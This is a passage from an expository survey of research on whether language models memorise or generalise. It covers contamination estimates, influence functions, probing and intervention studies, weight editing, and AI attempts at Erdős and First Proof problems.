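These experiments used far more copies than ordinary training data would contain. From the MBPP search, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test problem. To imitate this rate, they took 10,000 ordinary examples and replaced 500 of them with four semantic duplicates for each of 125 MuSR problems. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than the same models trained without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the model trained without duplicates fell from 57 to 51 per cent between the fifth and tenth passes.

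The rate came from MBPP, whose exercises are common in programming texts, whereas the search had found no duplicates of MuSR. The experiment therefore shows how contamination at that rate could affect MuSR scores, but it doesn't measure how much contamination has raised the published scores.

Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting results on a control benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. Like an active control in human training studies, it helps separate a specific cause from a broader improvement. If the model improves only on the target benchmark, that suggests shallow generalization. Improvement on both suggests something broader, unless the new training data also contain duplicates of the control problems, as they may well do when both benchmarks are sets of basic Python exercises.

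### Tracing answers to training documents

A search finds documents that resemble a problem, but they may not be the ones that influenced the answer. The direct test is to remove a document, retrain the model and see whether the answer becomes less probable. Repeating this for millions of documents would take too much computation, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions, a technique from statistics. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

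If the weight changes that make a document's text more probable also make the model's answer more probable, the document supports the answer. The influence of document d on answer a is approximately

influence = gₐᵀ H⁻¹ g_d

Here g_d lists how the training loss on the document, a measure of how improbable its text is, changes with each weight, and gₐ does the same for the answer. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Using its inverse gives less importance to weight changes that would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the training data.

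Suppose a model has only two weights, gₐ is (2, 1), and the curvature is 1 for the first weight and 2 for the second. A document with g_d = (1, 2) has an influence of 2 × 1/1 + 1 × 2/2 = 3, so it makes the answer more probable. A document with g_d = (−1, 1) has an influence of −2 + 0.5 = −1.5, so it makes the answer less probable. For a real model with billions of weights, researchers have to approximate H.

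Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* to study two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions involved arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, or simple equations. They then estimated how much each of 5 million passages from the pretraining data influenced each answer.

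The answers to 55 per cent of the factual questions turned up among the 500 most influential passages for the smaller model, and 30 per cent for the larger one. Answers to the mathematical questions turned up only twice for the smaller model, in pieces spread over separate passages, and never for the larger one. The influential passages for these questions often showed a procedure instead. For the slope questions, passages with a formula or code for calculating a slope were among the 100 most influential for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one.

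Passages that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers differed. Most pairs of factual questions lacked this correlation. Most control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning also lacked it, so similar wording is unlikely to be the main cause. Individual passages usually had less influence on a mathematical answer than on a factual one.

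These results suggest that the models had learned a procedure from many examples and applied it to new numbers. On the earlier scale of reuse, this counts as filling a known template with new values, which is well short of far transfer.

However, when Ruis and colleagues searched part of their sample, they found a full answer to only 1 of 20 arithmetic questions, so there was often no complete answer to recall. They found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20, but the passages containing them were not among the most influential. This second finding is better evidence against recall, because those answers were in the data.

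The sample also covered only a small part of the pretraining data, so influential passages with the answers may lie outside it. Ruis and colleagues thought this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, especially since the passages they found were so relevant. For the larger model, however, influence was more concentrated in the top passages for mathematical questions than for factual ones. This fits their interpretation less well, because reliance on many documents should have spread the influence more widely. They suggested that a fact may have to appear many times in the training data before a model memorizes it, which would spread the influence on factual answers across many passages.

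### Checking influence by retraining

All of this depends on whether influence scores identify the documents that affected the model's output. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings it tested. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of language models. It also estimates the effect of removing one document at a time, so it can miss the combined effect of many documents that explain the same method.

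Ruis and colleagues had checked their method on fine-tuning data, where removing the most influential documents and retraining lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, ran a similar check on models trained from scratch on Wikipedia. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena, such as the agreement between "adults" and "themselves". For each, they set aside the sentences that contained it and found the 60,000 most influential sentences among the rest, about 2.5 per cent of the data.

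Retraining without those 60,000 sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. This held for all 15 phenomena in all five models, with a median extra drop of about 12 points. Removing the sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on the others by a median of only 0.3 points, so the removed sentences weren't just generally useful text.

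The influential sentences shared few more words with the test sentences than random sentences did, but they met some of the phenomenon's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the random rate. Removing sentences chosen for shared words did less damage than removing the influential ones. The models evidently learned about each phenomenon partly from different constructions with related structure, which is a form of transfer. However, the models had only 67 million parameters, the evidence concerns only grammar, and the rules for excluding direct examples may have missed some.

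In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions find the examples a model needed to learn something. They trained small models with and without the sentences containing a grammatical construction or a fact. For test questions that only the model trained with those sentences got right, they checked whether the sentences received high influence scores. On average, the influential examples were relevant, but many didn't contain the construction or fact itself, and the results varied with the method and subject. The researchers warn that a high score may come from a feature that tends to occur alongside the one of interest. Influence scores are therefore a good way to choose which documents to remove, but retraining without those documents provides stronger evidence.

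### Memorizing and generalizing together

Researchers can avoid tracing documents by choosing what a model learns, for example by limiting its training to old texts or teaching it a new set of puzzles. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie.

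Suppose Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights." If Ben were a knight, both statements would be true, which is impossible. Ben is therefore a knave and Ann is a knight. If Ben instead says "At least one of us is a knave", then Ben is the knight and Ann is the knave. The same method solves both puzzles, but a model that repeats a stored answer to the first will get the second wrong.

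Xie and colleagues used such changes to define a memorization score:

score = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

Consistency is the share of correctly solved puzzles that the model still solves after a small change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 45 of those after the change, its accuracy is 0.9, its consistency is 0.5, and its score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.45.

The score can be positive without any memorization. A solver that has stored nothing and solves each puzzle with an independent 70 per cent chance would score 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Comparing scores on training puzzles with scores on new ones is therefore important. Xie and colleagues did this and generally found higher scores on the training puzzles, reaching about 0.5 for puzzles with eight people. Changing a statement produced higher scores than changing names or wording, so the models handled paraphrases better than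 new logic.

As training continued, both the memorization score and accuracy on new puzzles rose. Both can rise together because the score depends on accuracy as well as consistency. For example, if accuracy on the training puzzles rises from 40 to 95 per cent and consistency rises from 30 to 50 per cent, the memorization score increases from 0.28 to 0.475. The share of puzzles the model solves both before and after a change also increases, from 12 to 47.5 per cent.

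After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no explanations, GPT-4o mini solved 52 per cent of new eight-person puzzles, compared with almost none before. Each puzzle has 256 possible answers, so guessing would succeed less than 0.4 per cent of the time. There are about 10²⁴ possible puzzles of this kind, so copies in the training set can't plausibly explain the improvement. Training on puzzles with one number of people also generally helped with puzzles involving other numbers.

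Llama 3 8B improved even when every training answer misidentified at least one person. It can't have done so by storing correct answers, although it could still have learned from the people the answers identified correctly. GPT-4o mini did not improve in a similar test with five-person puzzles. Both models still relied on the usual rules, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero when the researchers reversed the roles so that knights always lied.

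Evidence that a model has memorized training problems is therefore weak evidence that it cannot solve new ones.

### Small models and narrow data

Such puzzles may have appeared in the pretraining data of Llama and GPT-4o mini. To rule out earlier exposure, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on strings of letters in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* They used two operations to transform the strings. One shifts every letter 13 places through the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR, and the other moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. The models learned to carry out two operations in a row and write down the intermediate string.

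The training data for one experiment contained every combination of operations except the move performed twice. Tested on that combination, the models wrote the correct intermediate string every time but the correct final answer only 0.01 per cent of the time. In another experiment, the models trained on the two different operations in only one order and were tested on the reverse order. They always gave the right final answer but the wrong intermediate string. Both orders give the same result, so a model could follow the practised order and still reach the right answer, which would look like successful transfer if only final answers were checked.

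Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters. Zhao and colleagues concluded that step-by-step reasoning of this kind is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They also derived a limit on how badly a model can do on new problems:

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BD + a sampling term

B is the largest possible loss, and D measures how much the training and test distributions differ, from 0 to 1. If the test problems never occur in training, D is 1 and the formula's upper limit on the loss is at least 2B. The loss can never exceed B, so the limit allows failure on unfamiliar problems but doesn't predict it.

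In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objected that the first version of the study used a model with only about 600,000 parameters, too few to represent large reasoning models. Goedecke also argued that the task is computation, with a fixed procedure and no need to try another approach after a mistake. A third objection was that the study did not compare models with people, who also struggle with unfamiliar problems.

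The current version of Zhao and colleagues' paper partly addresses the objection about model size. It includes models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and fine-tuned models with 8 and 14 billion, which showed similar patterns. But a larger model trained on only two operations still has little opportunity to learn that operations can be combined freely. The results may therefore reflect the narrow training data more than a general limit of language models. A model quickly learned a new combination when examples of it made up only about 0.015 per cent of the fine-tuning data.

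In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) obtained much better results with Qwen3-4B, which already had ordinary pretraining. They fine-tuned it on five operations, such as reversing or duplicating a sequence of symbols, and tested it on longer chains than it was trained on. The table gives its accuracy with and without written intermediate steps.

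| Length of training chains | 3 steps, written | 9 steps, written | 3 steps, unwritten | 9 steps, unwritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 92% | 22% | 11% | 1% |
| 3 steps | 99% | 79% | 76% | 5% |
| 3 and 5 steps | 100% | 90% | 51% | 6% |

If errors are independent, 79 per cent accuracy over nine steps corresponds to about 97 per cent per step. The model could also use an operation in long chains when its fine-tuning had included that operation only by itself. Its accuracy on nine-step chains was then 67 to 87 per cent, depending on the operation.

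The written steps recorded the current sequence and the operations still to come, so each new step resembled one the model had been trained on. When Liang and colleagues removed some of this information, average accuracy on seven-step chains fell from 85 to 68 per cent. Their experiment shows that models do not always fail on new combinations. It doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues' experiment, because the models, operations and format all differed. But Qwen3-4B's pretraining data probably included operations such as reversing a list, so Liang and colleagues had less control over what the model had already learned.

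### Discovery from facts seen once

Researchers have also studied which training data help a model produce true statements that the data don't contain. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, link this ability to monofacts, facts that occur exactly once in training. The idea comes from Good–Turing estimation, a statistical method that uses the share of observations that are one-offs to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20 per cent.

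In the same way, a high share of monofacts suggests that many true facts are missing from the training data. Earlier work had used this to argue that a well-calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often statements occur, must sometimes produce falsehoods. Uzunoglu and colleagues add a frontier of plausible but unsettled statements, each with a probability between α and β of being true. Leaving out the terms for sampling error, they show that

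α(1 − ρ)(m − c) ≤ expected probability of a discovery ≤ β(m + c)

where m is the share of monofacts, c is the calibration error, and ρ is the fraction of the model's probability for unseen statements that falls outside the frontier. If m is 0.3, c is 0, α is 0.2, β is 0.5 and ρ is 0.4, the probability lies between 3.6 and 15 per cent. The theory also implies a cost. If half the statements on the frontier are true, a model will produce about one falsehood there for every discovery.

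These bounds rest on the strong assumptions that each training document contains one true statement and that the documents are a random sample of those that could exist. They also assume that false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and that unseen statements outside the frontier are all equally likely to be true. Finally, the bounds require that the groups of statements used to measure calibration never mix observed statements with those on the frontier. In practice, training data contain many errors and long documents with many related claims, and α and β are hard to estimate.

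Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning two open-weight models to propose chemical formulas with given properties, and edits to DNA sequences with given effects. As they increased the share of rare training examples, the models recovered more of the correct answers. The formulas in the chemistry test appeared in a 2025 version of a database but not in the 2024 version used for training. In further chemistry tests, the relation weakened when the models trained repeatedly on the same data, as the theory predicts if calibration error grows. On new examples from the same distribution as the training data, falsehoods increased along with discoveries.

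The experiments vary a slightly different quantity from the one in the theory. In chemistry, Uzunoglu and colleagues counted an example as a monofact if its combination of elements occurred once in the training set, even though one combination can form several materials. They also set the share of monofacts by choosing the examples. Good–Turing estimation uses that share to estimate how much remains unseen, but it relies on a random sample, so choosing more monofacts doesn't mean that more remains unseen.

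Sets with more monofacts might lead to more discoveries simply because they cover more combinations of elements. To rule this out, the researchers kept 10,000 examples and 5,000 combinations in every set, and discoveries still increased with the share of monofacts. But with these totals fixed, adding monofacts also meant more examples for each of the remaining combinations. Each combination had two examples when there were no monofacts, while at 40 per cent monofacts, 4,000 combinations had one example each and the other 1,000 had six. The extra examples of those 1,000 combinations could have contributed to the increase in discoveries.

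Even if the relation holds, it describes how often a model produces new truths, not how it reaches them. The theory would count a new material as a discovery whether the model found it by applying a chemical principle from another family of compounds, changing one element in a familiar formula, or making many plausible guesses.

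## Measurements inside the model

Influence functions estimate which documents contributed to an answer but don't reveal the steps that produced it. To study those steps, researchers examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Unlike the model's weights, these numbers change from one prompt to another. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of activations for every token and passes it to the next layer.

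### Reading activations and changing them

Probing means reading information from a model's activations. A researcher records the activations for many prompts, labels each prompt with the information of interest, and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new prompts, the activations contain that information.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model adds the numbers from 1 to n by pairing them. A probe might correctly predict the total of each pair, which is 101 when n is 100 and 251 when n is 250. But this total is always n + 1, so the probe could be computing it from n, even if the model never uses the total.

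In an intervention, a researcher changes some of the model's activations and observes the effect on its answer. Here, the researcher could replace the activations that represent 101 with those that represent 103. A model that multiplies the pair total by 50 should then output 5,150, while a model that recalls the answer should still output 5,050.

### Two routes from Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model could reach the correct answer, Austin, in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it could use a stored direct link between Dallas and Austin.

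Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a more readable model, with 30 million features, to imitate part of Claude's computation. Many of these features respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas. The researchers traced how the features affected one another on this prompt and found two paths to Austin, one from Dallas through Texas and one directly from Dallas.

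The researchers traced these paths in the imitation, so they checked them by intervening on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened too, and the model named other state capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with the California features from a matching question about Oakland, and the answer changed to Sacramento, California's capital.

A stored link between Dallas and Austin cannot explain that answer. The model must have had a way to get from a state to its capital that still worked when the researchers changed the state. The result is strong evidence that the model could combine two facts to answer this question.

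The intervention doesn't show how much the normal answer depended on the Texas step, because it pushed the Texas features below zero, and a change that strong can alter the answer even if the path through Texas normally contributes little. The model also had a direct path to "Austin", so it might have given that answer even if one of the two paths had failed. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, leaves out the direct path and describes the model as combining independent facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response".

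The result also applies only to this question. The direct path might dominate for a city that people mention more often with its state capital. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their published cases as proof that a mechanism exists, without claiming it is typical.

Another case in the study is closer to transfer. When Claude added 36 and 59, one of the active features represented adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The same feature was active when the model predicted the publication year of volume 36 of *Polymer*, a journal founded in 1960. The year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998. So the model was using a stored addition fact in a citation that contained no visible sum. But it had probably trained on both sums and citations, so the experiment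 doesn't show that it learned the fact in one setting and carried it over to the other.

When asked how it had added two numbers, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. But measurements inside the model showed that one path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. A model's own explanation is therefore weak evidence of the method it used.

### More questions and longer chains

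Later studies have found similar intermediate steps in other models. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) tested Gemma 2 27B on puzzles built from pairs of linked facts, such as a city's country and that country's capital. The prompts never named the country, but the model appeared to infer it first, then use it to find the capital.

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) repeated the swap on 40 questions about national flags, using a model that processes both images and text. In one example, the researchers kept the image of the Canadian flag but changed the activations related to the country, and the answer changed from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". They excluded the words of the final answer when choosing what to change, so they did not simply insert the new answer. Changing the country alone sometimes redirected the answer, and changing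 the capital as well gave better control.

Longer questions don't always fit this step-by-step picture. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026, *Layer-Order Inversion*) tested two older models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, on questions with two to four steps. They copied activations from each question into another prompt to get the model to put the content into words. On four-step questions, Llama 3's final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate step, which became readable at layer 5.6. If the model had worked through the steps strictly in order, the answer should have appeared last. They found no such reversal on two-step questions.

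One proposal is that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers select among them. But an answer that appears in early layers could also come from a simple association. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could guess the answer, the United States, from her name alone. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

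A model can also know every fact it needs and still fail to combine them. In Liu and colleagues' data, when Llama 3 8B knew each separate fact, it solved 59 per cent of two-step questions and 41 per cent of four-step ones. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports, in reviewing earlier work, that later layers often fail to use an intermediate step that earlier layers have found.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) studied this failure in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models correctly answered up to 97 per cent of questions about single facts, such as a person's birthday or closest friend, but only about 1 per cent of questions about the friend's birthday. For some people, the researchers added training text that linked them to their friends' details. In models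 built like GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, accuracy on two-step questions about these people rose to as much as 71 per cent when the added text never named the friends, and to as much as 76 per cent when some of it did. Accuracy barely changed when the text always named them. For everyone else, it stayed at 1 or 2 per cent.

The models had probably stored the new links without learning how to combine facts in general. Their accuracy on three-step questions supports this, since it stayed near 1 per cent even for the people in the added text. However, the largest of these models had 774 million parameters. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that larger models could sometimes combine an invented fact from fine-tuning with a real one they already knew, though they failed to combine two invented facts.

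### Removing weights used for recitation

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) edits a model's weights instead of its activations to test whether reciting memorized text depends on different parts of the model than other abilities do. The method uses the curvature of the training loss, which also appears in the formula for influence. Averaged over many texts, curvature is high for parts of the weights that matter for many texts and low for parts that matter for only a few.

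The researchers split weight matrices in three later layers of OLMo 2 7B into components and estimated the curvature of each one:

curvature of component (i, j) ≈ λᵢ × μⱼ

Here μⱼ measures how strongly typical inputs activate direction j, and λᵢ measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in output direction i. They kept components in descending order of curvature until these made up 60 per cent of the total curvature, and removed the rest. If five components had curvatures of 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5, they would keep the first two.

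To test recitation, the researchers used training passages that the original model could continue word for word. Given 64 tokens of a passage, the model reproduced the next 48 without error 99.9 per cent of the time before the edit and 3.4 per cent after it. Recitation of famous quotations, which the researchers had not used to choose their settings, fell to 16.1 per cent. The edit impaired other abilities less than it impaired recitation.

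| Task | Share of original accuracy that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Recitation | 3–16% |

The model could evidently answer most of the logic questions without the components it needed to recite long passages. The edit also hurt factual recall much more when the information had to come from the weights than when it was in the prompt.

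The drop in mathematics is harder to interpret. In one school problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same working as the original until the last sum, where it gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. Losing a memorized answer to the whole problem would not explain why the method survived and only the addition failed. The model may have stored small sums, or addition may require precise calculations that the model needs for few other texts. Merullo and colleagues consider both explanations possible.

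Differences in scoring also make the tasks hard to compare. An exact 48-token match fails if one token is wrong. If errors were independent, a model that got each token right 93 per cent of the time would recite only about 3 per cent of the passages. On true-or-false questions, guessing alone scores about 50 per cent, so a drop from 60 to 57 per cent preserves 95 per cent of the model's original accuracy but removes 30 per cent of its margin over chance.

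The researchers also describe a logic problem that only the edited model got right. In its working, the edited model wrongly evaluated "False or not (True)" as true but still reached the correct answer. The original model made the same mistake and got the answer wrong, so the apparent improvement was luck.

A passage counted as memorized because the model recited it, and a task counted as reasoning because of the type of question it contained. But a logic benchmark can contain puzzles from the training data, as ZebraLogic did for Olmo 3. The edit is therefore good evidence that verbatim recitation and performance on these logic tasks depend on partly different weights, but much weaker evidence that the model had never been trained on similar logic problems.

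### Having a source and using it

Most of Gick and Holyoak's students could repeat the fortress story but did not use it until they received a hint. Researchers can look for a similar gap in a model by probing its activations for a relation and intervening on that relation to see whether the answer changes.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, tested three open-weight models on short analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", where the answer is George Orwell. They kept only analogies for which the model knew both authors. They also removed those it could complete without the first pair, since *1984* alone might suggest Orwell. They could read the relation "author of" from the model's activations more often when it answered correctly.

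The researchers then tried to repair the failures. Replacing the first pair with one that had worked in another analogy corrected 32 to 38 per cent of them. For the remaining failures, they copied the activations for the second item, such as "Jane Austen", to the word "as". This corrected another 26 to 38 per cent without adding anything to the prompt. In those cases, useful information seems to have been present in the model but not to have reached the place where it was needed.

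These figures probably overstate the effect, because the researchers tried many combinations of layers and reported the best one. It would be fairer to choose the layers using one set of failures and measure the effect on another. Changing the first pair can also correct some answers by chance, so a useful control would be to substitute a pair that had failed elsewhere.

*The Curious Case of Analogies* also used story analogies. A probe distinguished true matches from stories with similar wording 82.9 per cent of the time, averaged over the middle layers of Qwen2.5 14B. Guessing would be right half the time, so the activations contained information about which story was the true match, but this doesn't show that the model used that information to choose a story.

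*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with prompted answers on two tasks. One was to rank stories by how well they matched a given story, where a true match illustrated the same proverb. The other was to find parallel phrases in Latin sermons by Augustine. The score, mean average precision, is higher when true matches are nearer the top of the ranking. If a ranking places two true matches first and fourth, its precision is 1/1 at the first match and 2/4 at the second, for an average of 0.75.

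| Task | Probe on Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 1B, prompted | GPT-5.2, prompted | Claude Opus 4.5, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Sermons | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The probe and the prompted answers diverged on the sermons but not on the stories. McGovern and colleagues interpret the gap as knowledge that the small model has but fails to use when prompted. However, the probe may have succeeded by using information about position that the prompts hid. Parallel phrases usually occur close together, and ranking phrases by distance alone scored 0.98. The probe read activations from the whole sermon, which can carry information about position, while the prompts listed the candidates in random order.

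The probe also learned from labelled examples, so some of its success may come from that training. Training the same probe on shuffled labels would help show how much it can learn without any real pattern in the activations.

On the stories, the small model showed no sign of hidden knowledge, but its low score is weak evidence about stronger models. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did much better from the prompt alone. Their developers have not released the weights, so outside researchers can't run the same probes to check whether these models also miss analogies that their activations contain.

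## Research problems solved after the training data end

Even without access to a model's weights or training data, researchers can test it on problems whose solutions had not been published by its training cutoff (the date after which no text entered its training data). If the model solves such a problem without consulting outside sources, it can't have recalled that solution from its training data.

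When a language model solves a research problem whose first known solution was published after its training data end, it may still be recalling an earlier solution, because somebody may have solved the same problem years before in a paper that nobody connected with it. Or a published method may need only small changes, in which case the model has transferred the method, but perhaps only to a very similar problem. For example, the sum of the sizes of all subsets of a set of 37 objects may not appear in any text, but anyone who knows the formula for n objects, n × 2ⁿ⁻¹, only has to do the arithmetic.

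### "Open" problems with published solutions

Paul Erdős posed hundreds of mathematical problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. According to *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), "open" on this site roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and found none.

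In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten of these "open" problems. The literature search was useful but produced no new mathematics. More people then began trying AI systems on the list, and the mathematician Terence Tao set up a public wiki to track the systems' contributions.

In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, a research system built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on the 700 problems then listed as open. Only 13 of its answers correctly solved the intended problem. The researchers sorted these 13 by what they found in the literature.

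| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| Complete solution, apparently new | 2 |
| Solution to one part of a problem, apparently new | 3 |
| Aletheia's own argument, but an earlier solution turned up | 3 |
| Aletheia located a published solution | 5 |

Eight of the 13 problems had solutions in print. Nine solutions had once appeared new, but that number fell to five as the researchers and outside experts kept looking for earlier ones. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had answered one problem, apparently without its authors realizing that they had settled a question of Erdős's. A search for the problem's wording would probably miss a remark like that.

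The problems that Aletheia could solve were probably among the easiest on the list, and the easiest problems are the ones somebody is most likely to have solved before. So it doesn't follow that most problems on the list have hidden solutions.

For the three rediscoveries, the researchers read Aletheia's logs and found no sign that it had copied the earlier solution. But they couldn't tell from the logs whether Gemini had been trained on that solution, either directly or through a later text. Feng and colleagues call the risk of a model reproducing a solution from its training data "subconscious plagiarism". One of the three is the problem with a near copy in a Chinese olympiad selection test, a kind of text that training data often include.

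GPT-5.2 Pro solved problem 728, a question about factorials, and no earlier solution had turned up when Feng and colleagues wrote. But one of them, Kevin Barreto, who had helped to obtain the result, stressed that the argument closely follows earlier human ones and appears to draw on work by the number theorist Carl Pomerance. If so, the model transferred a known method to a new but closely related problem. Aletheia's solution to problem 1051 has no such obvious precedent, although it too relies on a classical idea.

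### Contamination as a matter of degree

Tao has suggested describing such cases by how far the existing literature contaminates the problem. Adamczewski and Bloom explain this scale in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. At one end, the model reproduces a full solution from its training data. Towards the other end, the solution recombines known results and techniques in ways that can count as legitimate research. The ten problems of October 2025 belong at the first end and problem 728 somewhere in between. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that a solution can be hard to place on this scale, since even a famous problem may need only a small, overlooked change to a known method.

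For their benchmark, Bloom selected 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Mathematicians had studied most of them for decades, so an overlooked solution is much less likely than it would be for an obscure question. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The model has no internet access, but it can consult a stored collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

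With a limit of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, and four other models resolved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra resolved three more.

One of the first two, problem 74, concerns infinite graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. Colouring a graph means giving each point a colour so that no edge joins two points of the same colour. In the graphs in this problem, any finite part can be coloured with two colours once a few edges are removed. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly the number of edges to remove grew with the size of the part. GPT-6 Astra proved instead that three colours are enough if this number grows slowly enough. A model that repeated the expectation in the literature would have got the answer wrong. GPT-6 Astra resolved the problem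 in all six attempts, and on a first reading Adamczewski and Bloom counted three distinct arguments among them. A single stored proof would be unlikely to produce that variety.

### Proofs that nobody had published

Mathematicians can contribute new problems from their own research instead of searching for earlier solutions to old ones. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) began doing this with *First Proof*, a set of ten questions that had come up in their work. They had solved each question in about five pages but never posted the solutions or presented them in talks. In February 2026 they published the questions with encrypted answers, which they decrypted about a week later.

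Some contamination remained despite these precautions. One author had posted a short sketch of a proof on a personal web page, and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro cited the sketch as if it were a full proof. Another question was a variant of a theorem that its author had published in 2024. A third question, by Tammy Kolda, was about speeding up a computation, and the best AI answer was better than Kolda's own. Kolda then searched for the answer's main idea and found it in an earlier paper that the answer did not cite. Kolda had recognised a good idea without knowing that it was already in print, so an expert's surprise is weak evidence that an idea is new.

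The second batch had stricter rules (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Contributors described in advance what was new in their proofs. They also tried their problems on several models, through a service that kept no data, and the organisers dropped two problems whose answers followed quickly from published results. The models solved none of the ten remaining problems. The organisers then ran four AI systems themselves, with no human help, and 30 experts graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. Two or three experts refereed each solution, which passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

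First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) followed in October, with new problems and separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. First Proof (2026) announced the main results. The table covers all four systems from the second batch and three of the five from the third. Most of these systems are harnesses, programs that call a model many times and check its output.

| Batch | System | Problems solved | Cost |
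|---|---|---|---|
| Second | ProofCouncil (mainly GPT-5.5 Pro) | 6 of 10 | $3,186 |
| Second | UCLA Moonshot (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| Second | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Second | Momus (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |
| Third | ProofCouncil (mainly GPT-6 Astra) | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |
| Third | GPT-6 Astra alone | 7 of 10 | $36 |
| Third | Humanize (Kimi K3, open-weight) | 0 of 10 | about $2,000 |

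The two batches contained different problems, so OpenAI's models may have risen from five to seven partly because the second batch was easier. ProofCouncil also lost one problem in that batch to a technical failure. But the best systems scored high enough to show that they can solve problems without published solutions.

The solutions are better evidence about transfer than the scores. In 2025 the mathematician Richard Schwartz published a proof that a strip of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to form a Möbius band, a loop with a half twist. For First Proof, he posed a variant in which the strip consists of triangles that change shape, so the published theorem doesn't apply. He wrote in advance that an AI system would have to either find its own proof or recognise that the paper was relevant, understand its argument and translate it to the variant.

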